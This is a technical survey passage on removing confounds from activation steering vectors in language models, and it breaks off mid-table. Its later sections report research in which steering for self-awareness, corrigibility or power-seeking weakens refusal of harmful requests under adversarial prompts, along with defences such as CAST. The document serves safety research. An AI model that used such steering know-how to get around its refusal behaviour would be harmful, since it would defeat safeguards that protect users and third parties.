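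To illustrate the first two, ojorgensen looked up the tokens that best matched the mean activation of stories in GPT-2 XL for each of three genres. The lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports were almost identical and began with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, science fiction gave "cosmic" and "interstellar", but sports still gave words like "swirling" and "clenched". When the mean activation of mixed stories was subtracted instead, the sports list became "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". ojorgensen presents these lists and a few steered completions as anecdotal evidence.

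Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, measured the effect of removing b. They steered GPT-J 6B, another early model, to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised the average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on two tasks. It did not help at every layer. The baseline was the raw mean activation, which still contains b. A difference of means between two groups already cancels b, so this result is not evidence that centring improves it.

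Centring does not balance a contrast set either. For two groups of equal size, subtracting the overall mean from the mean of the polite group gives

μ₁ − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 = Δμ/2

which has the same direction as before and the same proportion of confound. Centring on general text can reduce the confound, but only as far as that text resembles the polite group in length. If hardly any of the general text is polite and half of it is long, the result is about v_c + 0.4·v_s.

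*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested centring, which subtracts the average of all the concept means from the mean of the target concept. The test covered ten concepts and used two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic clusters. The direction from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data.

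### Rewriting texts to change one feature

Natural texts rarely come in matched pairs, but a language model can produce them by rewriting each polite text as impolite and each impolite text as polite. The main objection is that rewriting also changes other features. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one attribute of film reviews and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. Long texts are even harder to rewrite. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) points out that removing every reference to an attribute often takes several edits, so the smallest edit is not necessarily the best rewrite.

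In the worked example, suppose the rewriting model always produces the right politeness but makes a fraction r of its texts long, whatever the length of the originals. Pairing polite originals with their impolite rewrites gives v_c + (0.9 − r)·v_s, and pairing polite rewrites with their impolite originals gives v_c + (r − 0.1)·v_s. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average is v_c + 0.4·v_s for any r, so rewriting removes only half of the confound.

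Reber and colleagues address this problem by rewriting each text to the opposite label, rewriting the result back to the original label, and comparing the two rewrites. Both have passed through the rewriting model, so typo corrections and similar changes appear on both sides and cancel. In the example, both sides contain the same share r of long texts, and the difference of means is v_c.

They tested this on reward models, which score a language model's responses for training. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on the score, which should be close to zero. When they compared originals with single rewrites, the vowel appeared to lower the score more as the number of typos grew, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment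 classifier while increasing the share of long reviews that were positive. The estimate from single rewriting was close to correct but drifted as the association strengthened, while the estimate from double rewriting did not drift.

The proof for double rewriting requires the unintended changes to have the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and to add to the score without interacting with the target attribute. The proof carries over to steering if the changes add to the activations in the same way. The first requirement is doubtful for politeness and length, because polite phrases add words. If 80% of the polite rewrites are long but only 50% of the impolite ones are, double rewriting still leaves v_c + 0.3·v_s. Single rewriting would leave 0.55·v_s, so the second rewrite helps but does not remove the length component.

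*VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses rewrites for the opposite purpose, changing an irrelevant attribute while preserving the content being evaluated. It proves that the error in the estimated directions of irrelevant variation is at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ bounds the combined effect of noise and faulty rewrites, and λ measures the strength of the intended change. Checks on the rewrites therefore have to keep errors small compared with the intended change, but don't have to eliminate them.

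### Building contrasts automatically

AutoLexSteer, the method of Wang and colleagues, generates the whole contrast set automatically and filters it for known artefacts. It is mainly meant to steer between related words, for example to make a model write "bank" instead of "treasury". Each prompt lists clues to one of the words without naming it, as in a guessing game. The two lists share two or three clues, such as "money" and "finance", which keep the topic the same. Four or five other clues fit only one of the words, such as "teller" for a bank and "bonds" for a treasury. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts.

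Wang and colleagues took 15 common nouns as targets and found related words in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each pair of words, GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists, which then passed through four filters:

- A fixed set of rules removes lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, lists with vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
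- GPT-4o checks that both lists belong to the same domain and match in style and difficulty.
- A linear probe on the steered model's activations has to tell the two kinds of list apart with an AUC of at least 0.70. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive list above a random negative one.
- A last step merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remained. GPT-4o scored the steered text from Llama 3.1 8B out of 2 for its shift to the target word. The average was 1.28 in sentences that suit the target word, but only 0.66 in sentences that suit the related word, where steering has to replace one word with the other. In unrelated sentences, where steering should do nothing, the average was 0.18.

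They also removed each filter in turn. The score fell from 1.28 to 1.18 without the rules, to 1.11 without GPT-4o's check, and to 0.84 without the probe. But the probe keeps lists that the model separates well for any reason, rather than targeting artefacts, so a systematic difference in style would help a pair to pass. The filters that target artefacts made a smaller difference to the score, which does not measure whether steering also changed length or style.

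In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues compared clue lists for behaviours with the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. They chose the opposing words by hand, such as "comply" and "explain" for refusal. The scores below again run from 0 to 2. High scores are desirable for harmful requests and leading claims by the user, but on ordinary prompts they mean the model refuses or disagrees when it shouldn't.

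| Contrast set | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of ordinary prompts | Honesty about leading claims | Disagreement on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue lists steered more strongly and with fewer side effects. Since the two contrast sets differ in almost every way, the comparison does not show how much the matching and filtering contributed. GPT-4o also wrote the clues, checked them and judged the results, although its judgements agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87% of a sample from the word experiments.

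Even well-matched lists can differ consistently in content. The clues for "hospital" include "emergency" and "ambulance", while those for "clinic" include "appointment" and "checkup", so the direction towards "clinic" probably also reduces urgency. Filtering for length or style can't determine whether urgency is a confound or part of what distinguishes the two words, because that depends on what the words mean.

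### Conditioning on the confound

If the texts already exist and someone has labelled the confound, one can leave the contrast set as it is and compare like with like. Conditioning takes the difference of means separately among the long texts and among the short ones, and then averages the two results. In the worked example, this gives

long texts: (1.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0)

short texts: (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0)

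Both are v_c, so any weighted average of them is v_c too. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate.

Regression does the same with a formula. It fits the activations to both labels together,

h = β₀ + c·β_c + s·β_s + noise

where β₀, β_c and β_s are vectors, and uses β_c as the steering direction. With groups of equal size, the difference between the polite and the impolite texts is d = β_c + 0.8·β_s, and the difference between the long and the short texts is d_s = β_s + 0.8·β_c. Solving these two equations gives

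β_c = (d − 0.8·d_s) / (1 − 0.8²)

With d = (1.48, 0.64) and d_s = (1.4, 0.8), the numerator is (0.36, 0) and the denominator is 0.36, so β_c is again (1, 0), which equals v_c.

The regression also gives v_s, as the coefficient β_s. Comparing long and short texts within one politeness group gives the same vector, and *No Training Wheels* (2025) estimates the direction of a bias with this kind of within-group comparison. By contrast, d_s computed from the pooled texts is v_s + 0.8·v_c, so it contains much of the concept.

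Removing length first, instead of fitting both labels at once, shrinks the steering vector. Subtracting s·d_s from every activation and then taking the difference of means gives only 0.36·v_c, which points in the right direction but would have about a third of the effect at the usual steering strength. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result for networks that predict an outcome. When a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and correlates with the input, the input's estimated effect includes part of that variable's effect. In their example, a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans assigns a higher risk to any brain that looks male. Making the predictions uncorrelated with sex afterwards does not generally correct this error, so they refit the final layer of the trained network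 with the variable included.

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, compared regression with balancing on images of handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the digit's class in 98% of training images and in as few as 10% of test images. He regressed the network's learned features on class and colour together, then subtracted the colour term from the features of both training and test images. Accuracy stayed high at every level of agreement, while a network trained on balanced images lost considerably more accuracy when the association reversed, because its test features still contained colour. Regression's advantage does not apply to steering, which adds a direction to activations and does not need to classify them, so balancing and regression can both give v_c.

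He judged success by whether predictions still correlated with colour among images of the same class, and this check does not work for steering either. In the worked example, an activation's score along v_c is c + 0.6·s plus noise. This score rises with length, so the check would reject v_c even though it is exactly the right direction to add.

### Errors in the labels and empty cells

These results depend on correct labels for the confound. Suppose 10% of the length labels are wrong at random. Among the texts labelled long, 99% of the polite ones really are long, but only 50% of the impolite ones are. The texts labelled short have the same gap, so conditioning gives v_c + 0.49·v_s. A 10% error rate therefore leaves about 60% of the confound in the direction. The effect is this large because politeness and length are strongly associated, so a long text mislabelled as short is far more likely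 to be polite than impolite.

Conditioning also needs both polite and impolite texts at each length. The worked example has 100 texts per group, with 90 long and 10 short polite texts and the reverse for impolite ones. The two small cells make the conditioned direction 1.7 times as noisy as the plain difference of means. Discarding texts until every cell holds 10 would also balance the set, but would make the direction 2.2 times as noisy. If 99% of the texts followed the pattern of long polite texts and short impolite ones, conditioning would make the direction five times as noisy. Under perfect confounding, conditioning is impossible because neither length has both polite and impolite texts.

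The effects of the concept and the confound must also be additive. If politeness takes a different form in long texts and shifts their activations by v_c + u instead of v_c, the differences for short and long texts no longer agree, and their average depends on the weights. Equal weights give v_c + 0.5·u, while weighting each length by its share of the polite texts gives v_c + 0.9·u. Both are valid, and the better choice depends on the texts one wants to steer. One can check for this problem by comparing the two differences before averaging them.

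As the number of confounds grows, there are soon too few texts for conditioning. Ten features with two values each form 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs texts with and without the concept. Continuous features such as exact length must first be divided into ranges. Pfeuffer and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to prefer a model to balancing. A regression on ten features estimates only one extra vector per feature, but it assumes that the features' effects add even in combinations that never occur in the data, where comparing texts could not reveal a mistake.

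## Subtracting a known confound direction

Balancing, conditioning and regression all need the contrast set, and the last two also need labels for the confound. Someone who downloads a published steering vector may have neither, but they can still correct the vector by subtracting its component along a confound direction from another source. This takes one inner product, and the same confound direction can be used for every steering vector at that layer of the model. Researchers can also use subtraction to target a specific harm, such as a self-awareness vector making a model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

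### Orthogonal projection

Let u be a vector of length 1 along the confound direction. Orthogonal projection replaces the steering vector v with

v′ = v − u(uᵀv)

The inner product uᵀv measures the component of v along u, and subtracting (uᵀv)u from v leaves a vector v′ perpendicular to u. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proves that if the removed part accounts for a fraction ε of the squared length of v, then v′ has √(1−ε) times the length of v, and its cosine with v is also √(1−ε). Some researchers therefore rescale v′ to the original length, which also enlarges any confound still in it.

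Several confound directions have to be removed together, because if they overlap, removing the second after the first puts back some of the first. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each factor's vector off the directions of all the other factors at once, including a placebo direction for weekdays.

In the worked example, v_s already has length 1, so u = v_s. The inner product of d = v_c + 0.8·v_s with v_s is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which gives

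d′ = d − 1.4·v_s = v_c − 0.6·v_s = (0.64, −0.48)

The adjustment lowers the direction's cosine with v_c from 0.92 to 0.80. Adding the adjusted direction d′ moves an activation by 1 unit of politeness and −0.6 units of length, so steering towards politeness now shortens the text.

### Overlap and imbalance

Projection removed too much because the 1.4 combines the 0.8 imbalance in the contrast set with the 0.6 overlap between v_c and v_s in the language model. Subtracting only the measured imbalance gives the right answer:

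d − 0.8·v_s = v_c

Projection always removes the overlap as well, so its result does not depend on the contrast set. Even with perfectly balanced data, where d is already v_c, it returns v_c − 0.6·v_s, which introduces an error. When both patterns have norm 1, projection changes the length added per unit of politeness from the imbalance to minus the overlap. This reduces the error only if the overlap is smaller than the imbalance. Here the error shrinks slightly in magnitude, from 0.8 to −0.6, even though the cosine gets worse.

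The inner product of d′ with v_s is zero, but steering with d′ still changes the text's length. Politeness moves an activation 0.6 along v_s without making the text longer. To bring the inner product to zero, projection cancels that movement with −0.6 units of length. Steering along a direction whose inner product with v_s is zero therefore leaves length unchanged only if the politeness and length patterns are perpendicular.

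This argument assumes that the later layers can distinguish politeness from length. If they estimated length only from the inner product with v_s, adding v_c would affect the model as if the text were 0.6 units longer, and projection would be the right correction. Measuring the length of the steered replies is the only way to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

Unlike projection, subtracting the imbalance requires knowing the share of long texts in each group and how far an activation moves when a text changes from short to long. A unit vector does not give that distance. Someone who has both quantities can also run the regression and get the same direction. The imbalance is usually unknown for a downloaded vector.

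The confound direction must also be free of the concept. Suppose the confound direction is d_s = v_s + 0.8·v_c, the pooled difference between long and short texts. Removing the component of d along d_s then leaves 0.20·v_c − 0.19·v_s, which has 11% of d's norm and a cosine of only 0.50 with v_c. A separate contrast set for length, in which politeness is equally common among long and short texts, avoids this problem.

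### Editing the vector or the activations

Researchers use similar words for three different operations. Let P be the matrix that removes the confound. For orthogonal projection, P = I − uuᵀ.

- Editing the steering vector means adding α·Pv to each activation h. The model's own activations keep the confound.
- Erasing before estimation means applying P to the activations of the contrast set and then computing a steering direction from them. The model itself again runs unchanged.
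- Erasing during generation means replacing h + αv with P(h + αv) = Ph + α·Pv at every forward pass. This also removes the confound from the model's own activations.

For a difference-of-means vector, removing the confound direction from the vector gives the same result as removing it from the activations before computing the vector, because the mean of Ph is P times the mean of h, where h is an activation and P is the projection that removes the direction. For a trained classifier, the two results can differ. Removing the direction during generation is a much larger intervention. If the direction represents length, for example, the model can no longer use it for anything, including following a user's request for a short answer.

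The choice of P matters as well. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the form of linear erasure that changes activations least. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a label exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activation must have zero covariance with the label. Many matrices achieve this, and LEACE finds the one with the smallest average squared change in four steps:

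1. Estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations, and their covariance with the confound label.
2. Whiten the activations, which means subtracting μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Find the component of each whitened activation in the directions that correlate with the label. A label with two values has at most one such direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.
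4. Undo the whitening of this component and subtract the result from the original activation.

For a label with two values, such as long and short, the steps reduce to

h′ = h − d_s · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀd_s), with w = Σ⁻¹d_s

where d_s is again the pooled difference between long and short texts. LEACE thus uses the filter w to measure how much of the confound an activation contains, and subtracts that amount of the pattern d_s. Orthogonal projection uses d_s for both jobs. It also equalises the means, but it moves the activations further than necessary. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE gives the smallest change under any weighting of the coordinates.

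In the worked example, with equal group sizes and the same noise as before, applying LEACE to length and then taking the difference of means for politeness gives 0.31·v_c − 0.06·v_s. This vector's cosine with v_c is 0.985, compared with 0.50 for the orthogonal projection along the same d_s. Its norm is 17% of the original, so steering with it requires a larger α. LEACE does well here because its filter largely separates length from politeness.

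*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also covers SPLINCE, a variant that erases the confound while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label. This can help a classifier, but it cannot correct a difference of means. The covariance between the activations and the politeness label is proportional to d, so preserving it leaves d unchanged, including the whole confound.

Belrose and colleagues also tested erasure during generation by removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. The least-change form therefore avoided much of the damage, but some remained because the model depended on the erased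 feature. LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and Fel and colleagues found that a quadratic one can still recover an erased concept in image models.

### Subtracting part of the component

Partial orthogonalization subtracts only a fraction β of the component along u:

v_β = v − β·u(uᵀv)

Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives full projection. In the worked example, the result is v_c + (0.8 − 1.4β)·v_s, which equals v_c at β ≈ 0.57. This value is the imbalance divided by the sum of the imbalance and the overlap, so calculating it takes the same information as subtracting the imbalance directly. Without that information, one could steer with several values of β and keep the one that leaves reply length unchanged. This requires measuring the confound in the output, which is easy for length but harder for a confound such as tone.

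Evidence from personality steering supports removing only part of the component. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.68 between the directions for extraversion and openness, and −0.55 between those for agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all the trait directions perpendicular removed these dependencies but weakened steering substantially. The paper attributes this to the shared components being part of the model's normal range of activations, so that a vector without them has less effect.

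Projection can also remove the component that produces the steering effect. Ye and colleagues took vectors estimated from the model's answers and deliberately projected out a direction associated with carrying out the task. This consistently weakened steering, which suggests that the vectors had worked partly through that direction.

### Whether projection removes the side effect

Projection has worked on a narrow, well-identified confound. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector meant to make models explain by analogy also contained a component for the word "Imagine", about 10% of the vector's length. At twice the normal strength, the unadjusted vector caused Gemma 2 9B to get stuck in a repetition loop when answering a question about internet protocols. The paper's sample outputs from seven models steered with the component removed show no such loops. Those samples use settings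 reported separately for each model, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of strength.

Broader behaviours have proved more difficult. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases in which steering towards one behaviour also produces another. At each layer, the researchers projected the untargeted behaviour's direction out of the target behaviour's vector. The edited vector still produced the target behaviour, but the untargeted behaviour still appeared at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases tested, so the overlap between the two directions was at most part of the cause. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonal vectors for steering several traits at once, but acknowledges that they do not eliminate interference. For warmth and sycophancy, it suggests that some texts meant to show one trait may have shown both,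 a fault in the contrast data that projection cannot fully correct.

A more general reason for caution is that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects at every level of similarity between two behaviours' directions, including near zero. In three models, the ordinary cosine explained almost none of the variation in side effects on held-out data, with R² between −0.08 and 0.09 (1 is perfect prediction, and zero or less is no better than guessing the average). Cosines computed after whitening did somewhat better, with R² between 0.16 and 0.23.

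The cosine did predict one side effect very well, though. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for traits such as openness or self-awareness changes the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The paper compared each steering vector with a refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. In five of the six models, all but the smallest (3 billion parameters), the cosine between the two explained at least 85% of the variance in the effect under one type of adversarial prompt. Models answered more harmful requests when the steering vector pointed away from refusal, and fewer when it pointed towards refusal.

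Li and colleagues then projected the refusal direction out of the steering vectors, but not out of the model's activations. If the component along that direction had caused the whole effect, this should have eliminated it, but the effect shrank by only 15–25% on average in the five larger models. They suggest two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector perpendicular to one can still overlap with others, and later layers may recreate the removed component. Under the first explanation, the cosine predicts so well because it is a proxy for overlap with all of these directions.

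### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore stopped assuming that the right direction to remove was already known. Their method, CAST, learns a unit vector r for each steering vector, projects it out, and rescales the result to the original length. It chooses r by constrained optimisation with three measures:

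- On harmful requests, it minimises the loss of refusal, measured by how much the edited vector lowers the probability of words such as "cannot" at the start of the reply.
- On prompts about the target behaviour, the predictions under the edited vector must stay within a set distance of those under the original vector.
- On harmless requests that look harmful, the probability of refusal must not rise above that of the unsteered model.

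Gradient descent updates r. The weight on each constraint rises while r violates it and falls while r satisfies it. Computing one vector takes 90 to 120 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, much longer than a single inner product, but does not change the model's weights.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which they chose because these behaviours respond most reliably to steering. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over the three behaviours and seven test conditions, most of which used prompts designed to get around safety training.

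| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

On open-ended questions scored by GPT-4o, the edited vectors produced on average 105% of the original vectors' intended change in behaviour in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose by at most about four percentage points compared with the original vectors. The safety gain also extended to types of adversarial prompt that the optimisation had not used. Some results were weaker than these averages. With the corrigibility vector at 1.5 times the normal strength, the rate at which Llama answered harmful requests was still up to 12.5 percentage points higher than without steering.

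Removing one direction was enough. For power-seeking in Qwen 7B, removing two made the model slightly safer but cut the steering effect by more than half, and removing four or eight did not improve safety further. The constraints were also necessary. Without the constraint that protects the behaviour, the corrigibility vector in Llama lowered corrigibility instead of raising it, and without the constraint on harmless requests, wrongful refusals rose by 13 percentage points.

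Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety comes from a separable component of the steering vector. The results show that a vector close to the original can steer well without that loss. They are weaker evidence that the original contained a distinct harmful part, because projecting out a freely chosen r and rescaling can turn v into any direction less than 90° away from it. The optimisation can therefore add something useful as well as remove something harmful. The edited vectors made both Qwen models safer on average than no steering did, which removing a confound would not do by itself. Qwen 7B generally became safer whether they added or subtracted the edited vector. A simple push towards refusal does not explain this, because subtracting the vector should then have made the model less safe.

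The learned directions also differ between steering vectors, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 between behaviours in the same model. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector not used to learn them. The original sycophancy vector had raised the share of harmful requests answered by 10.6 percentage points, and removing the averaged direction cut this increase to 4.7 points. Running the optimisation on the sycophancy vector itself brought the share to 5.5 points below the unsteered level, so most of the benefit came from fitting the correction to the individual vector.

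## Removing nuisance variation without naming the confound

Balancing, regression and subtraction all require researchers to name the confound first, but a steering direction can contain many confounds that nobody thought of. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, a language model found immune signalling and fuel consumption in traffic among the topics in a single vector. Few researchers would have labelled their texts for either. Some methods therefore estimate a nuisance subspace, a set of directions judged to carry variation unrelated to the concept, and remove all of it from the steering direction. These methods need no labels for the confound, but they need other texts to identify the nuisance directions.

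### Components of neutral text

Emotionally neutral text is one source of such directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They built a vector for each of 171 emotions in four steps:

1. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories for every combination of emotion and topic. All emotions shared the same 100 topics.
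2. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, computed the principal components, and projected out of every emotion vector as many of the top components as it took to explain 50% of the variance.

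Because the emotions share the same topics, the subtraction in the third step removes the topics along with everything else the emotions have in common, including the story form and whatever distinguishes emotional from unemotional writing. It does not remove features that accompany particular emotions. If frightened characters tend to be outdoors at night and angry ones tend to shout, the fear vector still partly represents darkness and the anger vector exclamation marks.

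The fourth step is meant to reduce such leftovers. The principal components are perpendicular to one another and ordered by how much the neutral activations vary along them. With the top K components as the columns of a matrix U, the adjusted vector is

v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v

This is orthogonal projection with K directions instead of one. In the worked example, suppose half of the neutral texts are long and none are polite. The variance is then 0.26 along v_s and 0.01 perpendicular to it, so a single component, v_s, explains 96% of the total. The procedure therefore finds the length direction without a label, but projecting it out of d gives v_c − 0.6·v_s, the same overcorrected result as projection with a label.

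The 50% threshold is a convention. A feature's variance in neutral text does not measure how strongly it is associated with the concept in the contrast set. The method can therefore leave in a confound that varies little in neutral text and remove harmless features that vary a lot.

Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the projection because features unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced activation along the vectors. The projection smoothed some of the fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors, so those findings are not evidence that it removed anything important. They add that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". In the training stories, however, the vectors generally activated most where the text expressed or implied the emotion, which is evidence against a confound spread evenly through the story.

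*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the construction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training, using 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18% of the squared length of the emotion vectors, so a typical vector kept a cosine of about 0.91 with its raw version. If each dialogue supplied one averaged activation, the 500 dialogues would yield at most 499 components, and projecting out 499 random directions from Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would remove only about 11%. Under that assumption, the emotion vectors overlap with the variation in neutral text more than chance would explain, though the overlap could consist of confounds or of parts of the emotions themselves.

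The neutral texts in that replication were conversations between a person and an AI assistant, while the emotion vectors came from fiction. Features specific to fiction, such as a setting at night, probably vary little in such conversations, so the projection would leave them in place. After cleaning, at least 52% of the vectors still activated most strongly in unseen text on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Hollowell treats this as a confound in interpreting the vectors from their top activations. This doesn't necessarily mean the vectors themselves are confounded, because earlier work he cites found that language models summarise sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation.

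Other researchers have used the construction with far less text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. Forty averaged activations vary in at most 39 directions, so the nuisance subspace can cover only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses 250 neutral stories and checks the cleaned directions on new stories about 23 emotions. The correct emotion's average rank was 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. This result does not measure how much the projection contributed, because it compares the cleaned directions with chance and not with the raw directions.

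The clearest sign that the projection can matter for steering comes from *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), whose experiments include a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The raw direction for valence (pleasant versus unpleasant emotion) had less effect than the strongest random direction tested, but the cleaned direction had more. However, the projection did not consistently improve classification. Random directions are also a weak standard, since a direction can have a larger effect than all of them and still carry a confound.

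### Contrastive covariance steering

Texts about other concepts can replace neutral text. A researcher with texts for fifty concepts can use the texts for forty-nine to see how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the fiftieth. In contrastive covariance steering, Xenos and colleagues look for directions along which activations vary widely for the target concept but not for the others.

Let μ_c be the mean activation of concept c and μ_G the average of all these means, so that δ_c = μ_c − μ_G is the concept's displacement from the common centre. The scatter of concept c is the average over its texts

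S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the concept. The second form follows from writing h − μ_G as (h − μ_c) + δ_c, because the cross terms average to zero. For a unit vector w, the number wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of the concept's texts from the common centre along w. It is large if the texts differ from one another along w, or if all of them lie far from the centre.

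For a target concept t, the method looks for k perpendicular unit vectors w₁, …, w_k that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢᵀS_t wᵢ − r · Σᵢ wᵢᵀS̄ wᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢᵀA wᵢ, with A = S_t − r·S̄

Here S̄ is the average scatter of the other concepts, and the number r ≥ 0 sets how heavily their scatter counts against a direction. The matrix A is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors a₁, a₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and for any unit vector w

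wᵀA w = Σⱼ λⱼ (w·aⱼ)²

The weights (w·aⱼ)² add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and the best single choice is a₁. With k perpendicular vectors, the weights add up to k in total, and no eigenvector can receive more than 1. The maximum is therefore λ₁ + … + λ_k, which the top k eigenvectors attain. With these as the columns of W, the steering direction is

v_t = WWᵀδ_t

The projection keeps the part of the concept's displacement that lies in the chosen subspace and discards the rest. Fisher's discriminant divides by variance, whereas this method subtracts one scatter from another and keeps only the first k directions. A small k discards some directions along which the target scatters more than the nuisance, and a large k can keep directions with negative eigenvalues, along which the target scatters less.

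The worked example shows what r does. Suppose that many other concepts, unrelated to politeness, have texts of which half are long. The common centre then lies near 0.5·v_s, so that the target's displacement is δ = v_c + 0.4·v_s. The polite texts have a variance of 0.09 in length and the others a variance of 0.25, which gives

A = δδᵀ + (0.09 − 0.25r)·v_s v_sᵀ

plus a multiple of the identity matrix that does not affect the eigenvectors. With k = 1, the steering direction points along the top eigenvector.

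| Weight r on the other concepts | Length added per unit of politeness |
|---|---|
| No projection | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | −0.32 |
| 100 | −0.57 |

At r ≈ 3.7 the direction is exactly v_c. As r increases further, the direction approaches v_c − 0.6·v_s, the result of full orthogonal projection. At r = 0 its text-length component is slightly larger than without the projection, because the variation in length among the polite texts pulls the direction toward v_s. The right r depends on how much the concept and confound overlap and how unevenly the confound is distributed, both of which are unknown when nobody has labelled the confound.

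### The planted topic

Xenos and colleagues also tested the method on the topic-skewed dataset where centring had failed. The dataset's concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards open-ended concepts. The researchers compared their projection, which had no topic labels, with an "oracle" that used the labels to project out the topic direction.

| Direction | Steering score (0 to 2) |
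|---|---|
| Centred mean, natural mix of topics | 0.565 |
| Centred mean, skewed topics | 0.306 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, skewed topics | 0.543 |
| Oracle, skewed topics | 0.583 |

On the skewed data, the method recovered 86% of the gap between the centred mean and the oracle. Its direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction, compared with 0.849 for the centred mean. This is good evidence that the method can suppress an unlabelled confound when the other concepts' texts also contain it. The planted topic probably met that condition, since it came from clusters of the benchmark's own instructions.

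The projection does more than remove the topic. With skewed topics, the method kept 88% of its score on the natural mix, so its natural-mix score must have been about 0.62. That is higher than the centred mean's score on the same texts and higher than the oracle's score. Some of the benefit probably comes from discarding noise or other unwanted features. The score combines ratings of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and does not directly measure how often the planted topic appeared in the output. A cosine near zero does not show how often it appeared either, since concept and topic may overlap in the model.

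### Results on the benchmarks

In the main experiments, Xenos and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four benchmarks: AxBench, TruthfulQA, one covering the Big Five personality traits and one covering a set of basic emotions. When they tuned k and r for each concept, the method beat the six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for Gemma. The TruthfulQA score combines the shares of truthful and of informative answers. For the prompting row, the researchers instructed the model to work the concept into its responses.

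| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
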